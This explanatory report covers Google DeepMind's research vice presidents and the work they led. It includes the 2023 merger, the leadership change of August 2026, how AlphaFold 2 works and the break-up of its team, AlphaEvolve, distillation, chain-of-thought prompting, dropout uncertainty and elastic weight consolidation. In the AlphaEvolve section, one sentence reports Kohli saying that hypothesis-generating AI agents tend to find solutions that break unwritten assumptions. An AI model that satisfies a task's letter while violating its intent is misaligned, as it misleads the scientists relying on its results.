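# Google DeepMind's research vice presidents and science leaders, from AlphaFold to Gemini

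## The posts and who has held them

Google DeepMind is the unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, that builds the Gemini family of AI models and does much of the company's long-range AI research. Google created it in April 2023 by merging two laboratories, DeepMind in London and Google Brain in the United States. Research vice presidents and science leaders directed the work under the chief executive, and six of them are well known outside the company. John Jumper led the team behind AlphaFold, a system that predicts a protein's 3D shape from its amino acid sequence. Pushmeet Kohli founded the unit that applies AI to biology, materials, fusion and mathematics. Oriol Vinyals was one of the technical heads of Gemini, and Ed Chi worked on the chatbot that preceded it. Zoubin Ghahramani, a Cambridge professor, ran Google Brain before the merger, and Raia Hadsell came from robotics.

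Two of the six have since left. Jumper left for the rival company Anthropic in June 2026. Vinyals left in August to co-found a start-up, on the same day Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive.

### Two laboratories become one

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and continued to run it from London after Google bought it in 2014 for about $650 million, according to Cyprus Mail. Before the merger, its best-known systems were AlphaFold and AlphaGo, which beat leading human players at the board game Go. DeepMind had unusual independence for a Google-owned company, though Google had been gradually reducing it since the purchase, according to Cai (2026) in *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*, a Reuters investigation.

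Jeff Dean, already a revered engineer at Google, co-founded Google Brain within the company in 2011 and led it. Cai wrote in another Reuters story that it did its AI research separately from Hassabis's team. Its researchers played a large part in developing the Transformer, the neural network design that nearly all current language models are based on.

Sundar Pichai, chief executive of both Google and Alphabet, announced the merger on 20 April 2023. In *Google DeepMind*, the note he released with Hassabis, he argued that a single team backed by Google's computing resources would make much faster progress. Hassabis (2023), in *Announcing Google DeepMind*, told his staff that the work now required greater speed and simpler decision-making. Neither man mentioned ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released less than five months earlier. Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff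 burnout led to the unraveling*, recalls that ChatGPT's launch had led Google to declare a "code red" out of fear for its search business. It seems unlikely that the timing of the merger was a coincidence.

Hassabis became chief executive of the combined laboratory. Dean became chief scientist of Google, reporting to Pichai and serving both Google DeepMind and Google Research. Google Brain had been part of Google Research, which continued without it. Pichai's first project for Dean was a series of "multimodal" models, which handle images and sound as well as text, and which became Gemini.

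Koray Kavukcuoglu, who had started DeepMind's deep learning team, took charge of research. Ghahramani joined the research leadership and reported to him. Kavukcuoglu was also to lead a new Scientific Board, drawn from both sides of the merger, to oversee the progress and direction of research. In 2024 the laboratory also took on the Gemini app team, a move Google announced in *The AI opportunity*, so it now ran a consumer product as well as doing basic research.

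### Titles, project roles and names on papers

A research vice president at Google DeepMind directs a large research area and the teams working in it. Kohli, for example, founded and leads what Google Research's *Pushmeet Kohli* calls the AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit, which covers biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity. The biography on Chi's website, *Ed H. Chi* (2025), describes his remit as large language models and machine learning, with a focus on reasoning, recommendation and planning.

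Some senior leaders also had freedom over what their staff worked on. Three sources told Cai that staff under several of the leaders who left in August 2026 had "a rare degree of agency" to do research with no direct bearing on training Gemini. This freedom was specific to particular leaders and did not come with the title.

Since August 2026 Kavukcuoglu has had the final say on the laboratory's major decisions, a Google spokesperson told Reuters. No vice president can decide alone how to allocate computing power, for example. Google has too few of its Tensor Processing Units, the AI chips it designs itself, and the laboratory and Google's cloud division have disagreed over how to share them. Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, holds no executive title, but one of Cai's sources described him pressing for resources to go to particular lines of research.

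Military contracts are another example. Google signed an agreement with the Pentagon in April 2026 over the objections of some of the laboratory's researchers. Nolan reports that one of them, Alex Turner, had tried and failed to enlist Dean against it. Hassabis, as chief executive, was also in charge of overall strategy. In 2026 he hired a chief strategy officer to work with him on research, commercialisation and policy, according to CRN's *Google DeepMind Hires New AI Chief Strategy Leader*.

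"Vice president" is a company rank, while "Gemini co-lead" was a job on one programme, held by people of quite different rank. Co-lead Dean was Google's chief scientist. His co-lead Vinyals was a DeepMind vice president, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. The third co-lead, Noam Shazeer, left for OpenAI in June 2026.

Sources differ slightly on who the co-leads are. Cyprus Mail names Dean, Vinyals and Shazeer. Constantin (2026), in *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*, also counts Kavukcuoglu as a co-lead, the only one still at Google. Constantin was probably referring to Kavukcuoglu's management of the programme. Five of Cai's sources said that Kavukcuoglu had overseen model development for more than a year before August 2026, which put him above the technical co-leads.

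Chi's rank was separate from his role on projects. At Google Brain he oversaw the modelling work on LaMDA, a family of dialogue models, and in 2023 he helped launch Bard, the chatbot that Google later renamed Gemini, as "Research Platform Lead". His rank was Distinguished Scientist, and he was still listed that way in a biography that Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, published for an event in 2024. He became a vice president later, by 2025.

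Google Research's older page about Chi, *Ed H. Chi*, lists a 2022 paper on the abilities that appear in language models as they grow. His co-authors include Vinyals, Dean and Percy Liang of Stanford University. At the time, Vinyals worked at DeepMind but Chi and Dean did not, so the shared byline doesn't show who managed whom.

Managers present the reverse problem, because a unit head's biography largely lists what other people in the unit made. Google Research's biography of Kohli puts AlphaFold first among his key achievements, but Jumper and Hassabis received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it.

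### Six careers

| | Before Google or DeepMind | Joined | Posts | As of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Jumper | Doctorate at the University of Chicago | DeepMind, 2017 | Led AlphaFold; vice president | Left for Anthropic, June 2026 |
| Pushmeet Kohli | Ten years at Microsoft Research, finally as director of research for its Cognition group | DeepMind, by 2018 | Set up the Safe and Reliable AI team; founded the AI for Science unit; vice president of research; also chief scientist of Google Cloud | Vice president and Google Cloud chief scientist, according to Google's undated biographies |
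| Oriol Vinyals | Doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley | Google Brain, by 2014; later moved to DeepMind | Vice president; Gemini co-lead (project role) | Left 5 August 2026 to co-found Discovery Loop |
| Ed Chi | Area manager and principal scientist at Xerox PARC, the Palo Alto research centre | Google, by 2013 | Distinguished Scientist at Google Brain, then at Google DeepMind; vice president of research by 2025 | Vice president of research as of August 2026 |
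| Zoubin Ghahramani | Professor at Cambridge; chief scientist at Uber | Google, 2020 | Head of Google Brain; in Google DeepMind's research leadership from April 2023; vice president of research | Vice president of research as of mid-2026 |
| Raia Hadsell | Doctorate at New York University; robotics research at Carnegie Mellon and SRI International | DeepMind, 2014 | Head of robotics research; vice president of research | Vice president of research as of mid-2026 |

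The two departures are the most certain facts about the current situation. The Next Web's *Nobel laureate John Jumper is leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic* reports that Jumper spent nearly nine years there, and 9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* reports that Vinyals left with Dean on the day of the August announcement.

Kohli's position is a little less certain. Google's *Pushmeet Kohli* gives both of his titles but no dates, and the reported break-up of the AlphaFold team in July 2026 took away part of what he had been known for. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Pushmeet Kohli* is the source for the founding of the Safe and Reliable AI team in his early years at DeepMind, which neither of Google's biographies mentions. It is unclear whether anything changed for Chi, Ghahramani and Hadsell in the autumn of 2026.

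### The change of August 2026

On 5 August 2026 Pichai told the laboratory's staff that Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet. Hassabis would also keep leading Isomorphic Labs, the Alphabet drug-discovery company that grew out of AlphaFold. Kavukcuoglu would run the laboratory as senior vice president, reporting to Pichai, and would oversee the development of Gemini models, "Frontier AI research", and the teams for the Gemini app and for developers.

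In *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, memos published by Pichai and Hassabis, Hassabis explained the move as his own decision. He believed that artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, was close, and he wanted to give up daily management so he could influence what came next. The memos do not specify where Kohli's science unit fits among the areas Kavukcuoglu oversees.

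Less changed that day than the titles suggest. Kavukcuoglu had already become a senior vice president reporting directly to Pichai in June 2025, when he took the additional post of chief AI architect, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). He moved from London to Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, for that job. Two of Cai's sources said that Hassabis had handed the management of Gemini to his deputies soon after starting it in 2023. In August, the whole laboratory began reporting to Pichai through Kavukcuoglu, with no chief executive of its own.

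That last point upset people. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan, on condition of anonymity, that power was moving from London to Mountain View and that the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Employees quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* drew the same conclusion from the titles, since Hassabis had been a chief executive and Kavukcuoglu was only a senior vice president. A dozen people familiar with Google also described control of AI consolidating in California, according to a press report summarised in OODA Loop's *Google's AI shake-up boosts Brin as DeepMind's Hassabis steps aside*.

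Google denied it. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company remained committed to London, where Hassabis and much of the laboratory's leadership would stay. The spokesperson also said the laboratory would keep separate leadership and research autonomy under Kavukcuoglu. Google told Axios that Dean's departure and Hassabis's change of job were unconnected, although it announced both on the same day.

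Google's answer is mostly about where people work, and it may well be right about that. The engineers were talking about who makes the decisions, and the evidence favours them on this point. Google itself says that Kavukcuoglu, who works in Mountain View, has the final say. One source with direct knowledge told Cai that some London leaders had already lost influence over Gemini's technical direction after his move. Two others said that Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu announced at a staff meeting on 6 August that several non-technical teams would leave the laboratory and join Google's corporate structure. Nearly all of this testimony is anonymous, and people who feel they are losing influence are not neutral witnesses, but the staff meeting is a specific event, and Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about the structural changes.

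Research autonomy is harder to judge. At the same meeting, the leaders said that day-to-day work would not change. But Google did not immediately tell staff what would happen to the teams and projects whose leaders had just left, including those with the most freedom to work on things other than Gemini. In a memo quoted by Axios, Kavukcuoglu said his main focus was delivering the Gemini roadmap.

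By early October he had given The Information his first interview since taking over Google DeepMind, onstage in San Francisco. No later change in senior leadership was publicly known as of early December 2026, though Google could have moved teams at lower levels without announcing it.

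## Science: John Jumper, Pushmeet Kohli and the end of the AlphaFold team

Proteins do most of the chemical work in living cells. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape that largely determines what the protein does. The chemist Christian Anfinsen unfolded a protein and found that it returned to the same shape every time. In 1961 he concluded that the sequence of amino acids alone determines the shape. If he was right, a computer should be able to work out the shape from the sequence.

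Doing so took almost 60 years. In 1969, Cyrus Levinthal calculated that a chain of just 100 amino acids could take at least 10^47 shapes. Trying them at random would take longer than the age of the universe, but real proteins fold in milliseconds, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper on the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, *They have revealed proteins’ secrets through computing and artificial intelligence* (2024). Biologists had to measure shapes in the laboratory instead, mostly with X-rays. Measuring a single structure can take years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to Kohli's essay *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed* (*Daedalus*, 2026).

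In 1994 researchers set up CASP, a blind test held every two years. Entrants predict the structures of proteins from their sequences, and the organisers compare the predictions with measurements that other scientists have just made but not yet published. Before 2018 the best entries reached an accuracy of about 40%. The academy puts the level needed for success at 90%.

Simulating the physics of folding took too much computing power, so by around 2010 researchers had begun to look to evolution for clues, as *Starting at Go* recounts. Different species have slightly different versions of the same protein. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a change in one tends to go with a change in the other, even if they are far apart along the chain. By comparing enough related sequences, researchers can therefore work out which parts of a protein are close together.

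### When the project began

DeepMind's first AlphaFold used this idea. A neural network predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate step adjusted a model of the chain to fit them. AlphaFold won CASP in 2018, scoring 52.8 against the runner-up's 36.6 on proteins with no known structure to copy from, according to *Before and after AlphaFold2*. Its accuracy was only about 60%.

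Scientific American's *DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed* dates the start of the AlphaFold project to 2018. Gairdner's *John Jumper*, a profile from the Canadian foundation that honoured him for AlphaFold, dates it to 2016, with Hassabis as project leader from the beginning. The earlier date is more plausible, since the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences says Jumper applied to DeepMind in 2017 because he had heard rumours that it was already working on protein structures.

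It is also unclear exactly when Jumper took charge. The academy says DeepMind promoted him after the team reached a dead end following its 2018 win. But Jumper finished his doctorate in 2017, and in his farewell post, which The Next Web quotes, he thanked Hassabis for letting him lead the team "just six months after finishing my PhD". That would be mid-2018 at the latest, probably before the CASP results were known. Gairdner also says he became research lead in 2018, with the job of redesigning the system from scratch. Perhaps he began the redesign while the first version was still competing.

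Jumper had simulated the movements of proteins at D. E. Shaw Research, and during his doctorate he looked for ways to do it with less computing power. At DeepMind he switched from simulation to direct prediction. Nobody knew at first how to make that work, so Hassabis pushed for what Jumper called "leaderboard-driven development", according to the Association of Marshall Scholars' *The Prediction Problem*. The team aimed to do well on 100 proteins new to the system and tracked its ideas on a leaderboard.

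### How AlphaFold 2 works

The result was AlphaFold 2. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), published in *Nature*, describes the system. The user enters a protein's amino acid sequence. The software then searches large databases, one of which covers about 2.2 billion sequences, for related sequences and lines up the matches in a table, with a row for each sequence and a column for each position in the chain. If a similar protein already has a measured structure, the software can use that as a template, but it doesn't need one.

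The main network, called the Evoformer, works on the table of related sequences and a second table at the same time. The second table has an entry for every pair of residues (the amino acids in the chain), representing how the two relate in space. A protein of 300 residues has 90,000 entries. The Evoformer has 48 blocks, and in each one information passes between the tables in both directions. The network uses patterns of linked changes in the sequences to update the pair table, and the pair table affects which parts of the sequences the network gives most weight to.

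The pair table also has to describe a structure that can exist in three dimensions. For any residues i, j and k, the distance from i to k can't be greater than the distance from i to j plus the distance from j to k. The Evoformer therefore updates each pair using the other two sides of the triangles it belongs to.

A second network, the structure module, places the atoms. It treats each residue as a separate rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the module repeatedly moves and turns them. At this stage it lets the links between neighbouring residues break, so that one part of the protein can shift without moving the rest. Small networks set the angles of the side chains, the parts that differ from one amino acid to another.

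AlphaFold 2 then feeds its output back into the network and repeats the process, which Jumper and colleagues call "recycling". To see how the predicted structure developed, they extracted 192 structures, one after each of the network's 48 blocks on four successive passes. The prediction for one bacterial protein reached its final shape within the first few blocks. The prediction for ORF8, a small protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, changed shape several times and needed nearly the full depth of the network.

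The network also estimates the accuracy of its prediction at each residue, on a scale of 0 to 100. Across 10,795 protein chains, this confidence score had a correlation of 0.76 with the actual accuracy. Biologists rely on it to decide which parts of a prediction to use. After the network's final pass, conventional physics software repairs any remaining broken links between residues, which makes the structure more realistic but no more accurate.

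The team trained the network on structures published up to April 2018. The main training error measures where each atom is from the point of view of each residue. If a residue k has orientation Rₖ and position tₖ, an atom i is at xᵢ, and asterisks mark the true values, the error is

‖ Rₖ⁻¹(xᵢ − tₖ) − Rₖ*⁻¹(xᵢ* − tₖ*) ‖

with a cap on how much any one error can count. Training reduces this over all atoms and residues, so each atom has to be in the right place relative to its surroundings. It also penalises mirror images, which have all the right distances but the wrong handedness. The team then had a trained network predict structures for about 356,000 further sequences and used the most confident predictions as extra training data for a new one.

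### The 2020 result and its limits

At CASP in 2020, AlphaFold 2's median error for the protein backbone was 0.96 ångströms, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The comparison covered 146 entries and 87 protein domains, which are sections that fold more or less independently. CASP also ranks teams by a summed score. *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates* reports scores of 244.0 for AlphaFold 2 and 92.1 for the runner-up, David Baker's group at the University of Washington.

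AlphaFold was also accurate outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 newer protein chains that had no close match in the training data.

Jumper and colleagues reported that the system's accuracy fell substantially when there were fewer than about 30 related sequences to compare. It was also much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other proteins. They had trained it to predict the structure most likely to appear in the public database of measured proteins, so its predictions don't describe everything a protein does in a cell. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind released in 2024, extended the predictions to interactions with DNA, RNA and potential drug molecules.

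### Credit and the Nobel Prize

The 2021 paper has 34 authors, with Jumper first and Hassabis last. The others include Vinyals, Kavukcuoglu and Kohli, as well as Martin Steinegger of Seoul National University, who was from outside the company. Kohli describes AlphaFold as his team's work and credits Jumper with leading the redesign, while the academy says Jumper and Hassabis led it together. Hassabis had chosen the problem and led the project before Jumper arrived.

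The 2024 prize went half to Baker, "for computational protein design", and half jointly to Hassabis and Jumper, "for protein structure prediction". The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' announcement, *They cracked the code for proteins’ amazing structures* (2024), credits the pair with developing AlphaFold 2 and using it to predict the structures of virtually all 200 million known proteins. A science Nobel can go to at most three people, so with Baker included, only two could come from DeepMind.

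DeepMind put the predictions in a free database, and Kohli writes that more than three million scientists have used it. Jumper told TIME that he was proudest of making all of structural biology "five or ten per cent faster".

### How Kohli's unit chooses problems

Kohli set up the AI for Science unit at Hassabis's encouragement. In his *Daedalus* essay, he says he looks for "root node" problems, scientific bottlenecks whose solution would make many later discoveries possible. He then asks whether scientists broadly agree that traditional methods won't solve the problem within ten years. Protein folding also suited AI because it had a huge number of possible answers, a clear measure of success and decades of experimental data.

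The unit applied the same approach to materials and mathematics. GNoME, a system for finding new materials, learned from about 48,000 known stable ones and proposed 2.2 million more, 380,000 of which it predicted would be stable. Kohli equates this to 800 years of scientific progress, which seems generous because most of these materials exist only as predictions. He acknowledges that laboratories still need to make and test the promising ones. AlphaProof learned to write mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Together with a geometry system, it solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a silver medal.

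Each of these systems was built for one kind of problem. The unit's newer systems use Gemini and are much more general. The AI co-scientist, launched in 2025, is a group of AI agents that read the scientific literature and propose hypotheses and experiments. AlphaEvolve, from the same year, writes and improves computer programs.

### AlphaEvolve

To use AlphaEvolve, a person supplies a basic program and an automatic test that scores any new version. The system puts some of the best programs so far into a prompt, and Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast, lightweight model produces many ideas, and a more powerful one produces fewer but better ones. AlphaEvolve runs each new program, scores it and stores it in a database, from which it picks the programs for the next prompt. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the changes to mutations in evolution,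 except that the language model makes them intelligently instead of at random.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is in matrix multiplication, the operation on grids of numbers that takes up much of the computing in AI. The ordinary way to multiply two 4×4 grids takes 64 multiplications of individual numbers. A method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. AlphaEvolve found one that takes 48 and also works for complex numbers, as Google DeepMind announced in *AlphaEvolve* (2025). It did this by improving a program that searches for multiplication methods.

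Saving one multiplication matters because large grids can be split into smaller ones and the same trick repeated at every level. The work for N-by-N grids then grows roughly as N^2.792, according to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), compared with N^2.807 for Strassen's method. Methods with lower exponents are known but impractical. Across 54 sizes of matrix multiplication, AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in 38, beat it in 14 and fell short in two.

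Google DeepMind also tried it on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%. Most of these experiments took only hours to set up. AlphaFold had taken a dedicated team several years, so the unit had reason to put more effort into general systems.

By 2026 the unit had results from well beyond mathematics. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports these among the most significant:

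- In genetics, it improved a program that corrects DNA sequencing errors, which cut mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%.
- In electricity, it raised the share of cases in which an AI model found a workable plan for running a power grid from 14% to over 88%.
- In quantum computing, it designed circuits with a tenth of the error of earlier ones, so that Google's Willow processor could run complex molecular simulations.
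- In mathematics, it helped Terence Tao and others solve some of the problems that Paul Erdős left behind.

Google also uses AlphaEvolve to design its AI chips. In July 2026 it made the system generally available to cloud customers, according to an update to a post by Vuskovic and Nawalgaria (2025).

AlphaEvolve only works where a computer can score the answer, which rules out a lot of science. Kohli says scientists also have to state a problem very precisely when they use agents that generate hypotheses, because otherwise the agents tend to find solutions that break unwritten assumptions. He expects scientists to spend less time solving puzzles and more time framing questions.

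### The end of the AlphaFold team

Jumper had stopped working on proteins before he left Google. Earlier in 2026 he and Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, joined "Code Strike", an internal team trying to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in AI coding. This comes from a Financial Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*.

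Jumper announced on X in mid-June that he would join Anthropic after taking a break. He gave no reason for leaving, though Singh (2026), in *US scientist John Jumper to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic*, a Reuters story, placed the move in the context of a "fierce talent war" between AI companies. Adler and Alexander Pritzel, the third-named author of the 2021 paper, were also going to Anthropic. Both companies confirmed Jumper's move but did not announce what he would work on. Anthropic had launched a product for biology and drug discovery earlier in the year, which would be an obvious fit, but his last job at Google was in coding.

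The Financial Times reported on 29 July that DeepMind had broken up the AlphaFold team. Most of the original authors had changed jobs internally over the past year, and almost a quarter of the full-time DeepMind authors had left the company. Those who stayed had gone to Gemini projects, enzyme design, nuclear fusion and genomics, and others had moved to Isomorphic Labs. DeepMind confirmed the internal moves, but a spokesperson told Scientific American that many of them had happened more than a year earlier. The accounts differ somewhat on timing, but both suggest that the team dispersed gradually, so Jumper's resignation can't have been the main cause.

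Kohli told the Financial Times that for nine years the strategy had been to focus on "grand challenges", with a concrete goal for every project. "The strategy has evolved," he said. According to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*, he said in the interview that the laboratory was now also building Gemini systems to help scientists and eventually automate some of their work. The Decoder went further than Kohli did, concluding that DeepMind was abandoning its old approach. But fusion and enzyme design are still specific scientific problems, and Kohli's essay, published only months before the interview, described choosing root-node problems as current practice. Priorities had still changed, since some of the people who had made the old approach succeed were now working on Gemini.

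Money may have played a part in the break-up, though no one at DeepMind has publicly given it as the reason. Hassabis's decision to give AlphaFold away had reportedly caused friction inside Google because it brought prestige but little direct revenue.

Biologists outside the company were mostly unworried. John Moult, who co-founded CASP and said in 2020 that AlphaFold had "largely solved" structure prediction, told Scientific American that the decision was "not surprising". Debora Marks of Harvard Medical School, whose group developed some of the methods that AlphaFold built on, said she would have done the same: "Why would you carry on if you were already done?"

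The problem CASP had set in 2020 was solved, but many proteins switch between several shapes as they work, and researchers still struggle to predict those shapes or how other molecules will bind to them. Moult said a "whole string" of such problems remained. In his essay, Kohli also lists how proteins move and what they do as open questions, and says scientists on his team are working on both.

Much of that work can continue without the original team. The database and prediction server are still online, and DeepMind released AlphaFold 3's code and trained model to academic researchers in 2024. Independent groups have since built their own versions, which is why Moult doubts the break-up will do much harm.

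## Gemini and general research: Oriol Vinyals, Ed Chi, Zoubin Ghahramani and Raia Hadsell

Some of the AlphaFold researchers later worked on Gemini, which relies on much more general methods than a protein predictor does. Vinyals, Chi, Ghahramani and Hadsell all worked on such methods before Gemini existed. Between them, they helped work out how to shrink a large model, get it to reason in steps, tell when it is unsure, and teach it something new without erasing what it has already learned.

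### Oriol Vinyals and distillation

According to Constantin's *Google DeepMind shakeup* (2026), Vinyals joined Google in 2013 after what he called "a quick email exchange" with Dean. In 2015, he and Dean wrote a paper with Geoffrey Hinton, a neural network pioneer who then worked at both Google and the University of Toronto.

In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to imitate a very large one, or a group of networks whose predictions were averaged. They called this distillation. The larger systems were often the most accurate, but they could require too much computation to run for large numbers of users. Rich Caruana and his collaborators had already shown that a small model could learn from a group of models, and the 2015 paper gave a more general method.

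The small network could just learn the large one's final answers, but that would throw away useful information. Given a photo of a BMW, a good image classifier assigns a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot". These wrong answers show which things the large network treats as similar. But the probabilities are so close to zero that they barely affect the small network's training, so Hinton and colleagues flattened them. A classifier gives each class i a raw score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

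qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the "temperature", which is normally 1. Raising it brings the probabilities closer together. Suppose the large network gives the photo these scores:

| Class | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 10 | 99.3% | 66.5% |
| Garbage truck | 5 | 0.67% | 24.5% |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.005% | 9.0% |

The order of the probabilities stays the same, but at the higher temperature the small network gets a strong signal that a BMW is more like a garbage truck than a carrot. The small network trains at the same high temperature and uses T = 1 after training. It can also learn from the correct labels as it trains. Raising the temperature weakens the training signal from the soft probabilities by a factor of about T², so the researchers multiply that signal by T² to keep it in balance with the signal from the labels.

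They tested this on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test images. A smaller one made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but only 74 when it also learned from the large network at a temperature of 20. The researchers then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they corrected its bias against answering "3", it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test, because the large network's probabilities for images of other digits had carried enough information about what a 3 looks like.

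Distillation also worked for speech recognition. Averaging ten networks raised accuracy on short slices of sound from 58.9% to 61.1%, and a single network distilled from the ten reached 60.8%.

Vinyals also worked on seq2seq, an early neural-network method for turning one sequence into another, such as a sentence into its translation. At DeepMind he co-led AlphaStar, which played the strategy game StarCraft II, and later co-led Gemini. The source for his AlphaStar role is his own farewell post, which Constantin summarises.

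### Ed Chi and reasoning in steps

Chi worked on LaMDA, a dialogue model whose largest version had 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). Google trained it on web documents, conversations and Wikipedia. In 2022 Chi and his colleagues at Google Brain tested two ways of getting better answers from LaMDA and other models without retraining them.

People usually prompted a model by showing it a few questions with their answers and then asking a new one. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) added the reasoning to the example answers. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. The sample answer explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and 5 + 6 = 11. The new question was about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. After ordinary examples, the model wrongly answered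 27. After examples with reasoning, it worked out that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9.

With eight of these examples, Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM solved about 57% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, more than double its score with ordinary prompting. The previous best was 55%, from a version of GPT-3 that had extra training on such problems and a second model to check its answers. Chain-of-thought prompting helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and did worse than when they answered directly.

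Wei and colleagues then tried to find out why it worked. Asking the model to write a row of dots before its answer didn't help, so the benefit didn't come just from extra computation. Putting the reasoning after the answer didn't help either. They also read 50 of LaMDA's solutions that reached the right answer and found the reasoning sound in 48. They called it an open question whether the written steps fully explain what happens inside the model.

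One mistake in a chain of reasoning can ruin the answer. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had the model answer each question 40 times, with some randomness, and took the most common final answer. This helps because mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers, while sound reasoning repeatedly leads to the same one. PaLM's score on GSM8K rose from 56.5% to 74.4%, and LaMDA's from 17.1% to 27.7%. However, the model has to write 40 solutions instead of one, and the method needs short answers that a program can compare.

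These scores are now only of historical interest, but spending more computation on each answer is still useful. It sometimes lets smaller models beat much larger ones, according to *LLM Post-Training* (2025), a survey of reasoning methods.

Chi was one of nine authors on the chain-of-thought paper and one of eight on the other paper, so it's hard to say how much of either idea was his. His work on LaMDA and Bard, Google's conversational products, is easier to identify.

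### Zoubin Ghahramani and uncertainty

Wang and colleagues also tried giving more weight to answers to which the model assigned a higher probability. This didn't improve on a simple vote, because the model assigned about the same probability to its right and wrong solutions. Ghahramani had studied a similar problem with Yarin Gal at Cambridge several years earlier.

In *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, Gal and Ghahramani (2015) pointed out that a classifier's output probability can be a poor measure of confidence, because a network can assign a probability of 1 to an answer about something unlike anything in its training data. A Bayesian statistician would check whether many versions of the network that fit the data agree, but doing this properly usually takes far too much computing power.

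Gal and Ghahramani found a cheap approximation using dropout, a common training technique. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which makes the network less likely to memorise its examples. Engineers normally turn dropout off once training is over. Gal and Ghahramani left it on and ran the same input through the network T times (here T is a count and has nothing to do with temperature). Each pass uses a different random selection of units and gives a slightly different prediction ŷₜ. For a single number, the final prediction and its uncertainty are

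mean = (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ

variance = 1/τ + (1/T) Σₜ ŷₜ² − mean²

The term 1/τ is a constant that allows for noise in the data, and the rest measures how much the predictions differ between passes. Suppose five passes predict 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13. Their mean is 11 and their variance is 2. If they predict 2, 7, 11, 14 and 21, the mean is still 11, but the variance is about 41, so the prediction is much less trustworthy.

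Gal and Ghahramani also justified the method mathematically by showing that training with dropout is equivalent to approximating a deep Gaussian process, a statistical model that describes a range of possible functions instead of a single best one. Engineers can therefore use the method on any network they have already trained with dropout.

In one experiment, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa in Hawaii and tested how well they extrapolated. Far from the data, an ordinary network predicted a nonsensical value with high confidence. With dropout left on, the prediction was still wrong, but the results varied widely between passes, a sign that it was unreliable. A post office could use this sign to route hard-to-read addresses to a human sorter.

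However, the size of the spread depends on the network's design. The researchers normally plotted a band of two standard deviations around the prediction, but for one type of network they plotted eight to make the band visible. The estimates are therefore better for comparing predictions than for measuring risk exactly.

Ghahramani published this work five years before he joined Google, where his job was mostly management. Papers show little of what the head of a large laboratory contributes. The two reasoning papers came from Google Brain, which he ran before the merger, but he is not an author of either.

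### Raia Hadsell and continual learning

Neural networks also tend to forget earlier tasks when trained on new ones, because the new training changes the weights (the strengths of the connections) that the network needed for the earlier tasks. Training on data from all the tasks together prevents this, but requires storing and replaying more data as the number of tasks grows.

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, looked for a solution in the brain. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow stronger and stay that way, and the mouse loses the skill if researchers erase those changes. Hadsell was the paper's last author, a position that usually goes to the senior researcher. The team's method, elastic weight consolidation, makes the weights that mattered most for an old task harder to change. While the network learns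 task B after task A, training minimises

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θ*ᵢ)²

L_B is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of a weight and θ*ᵢ is its value after task A. The number λ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. Fᵢ, the Fisher information, estimates how much performance on task A depends on that weight. The penalty pulls each weight back towards its old value like a spring, and the spring is stiffer for important weights. With λ = 1, moving a weight by 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty if its F is 100, but only 0.005 if its F is 1.

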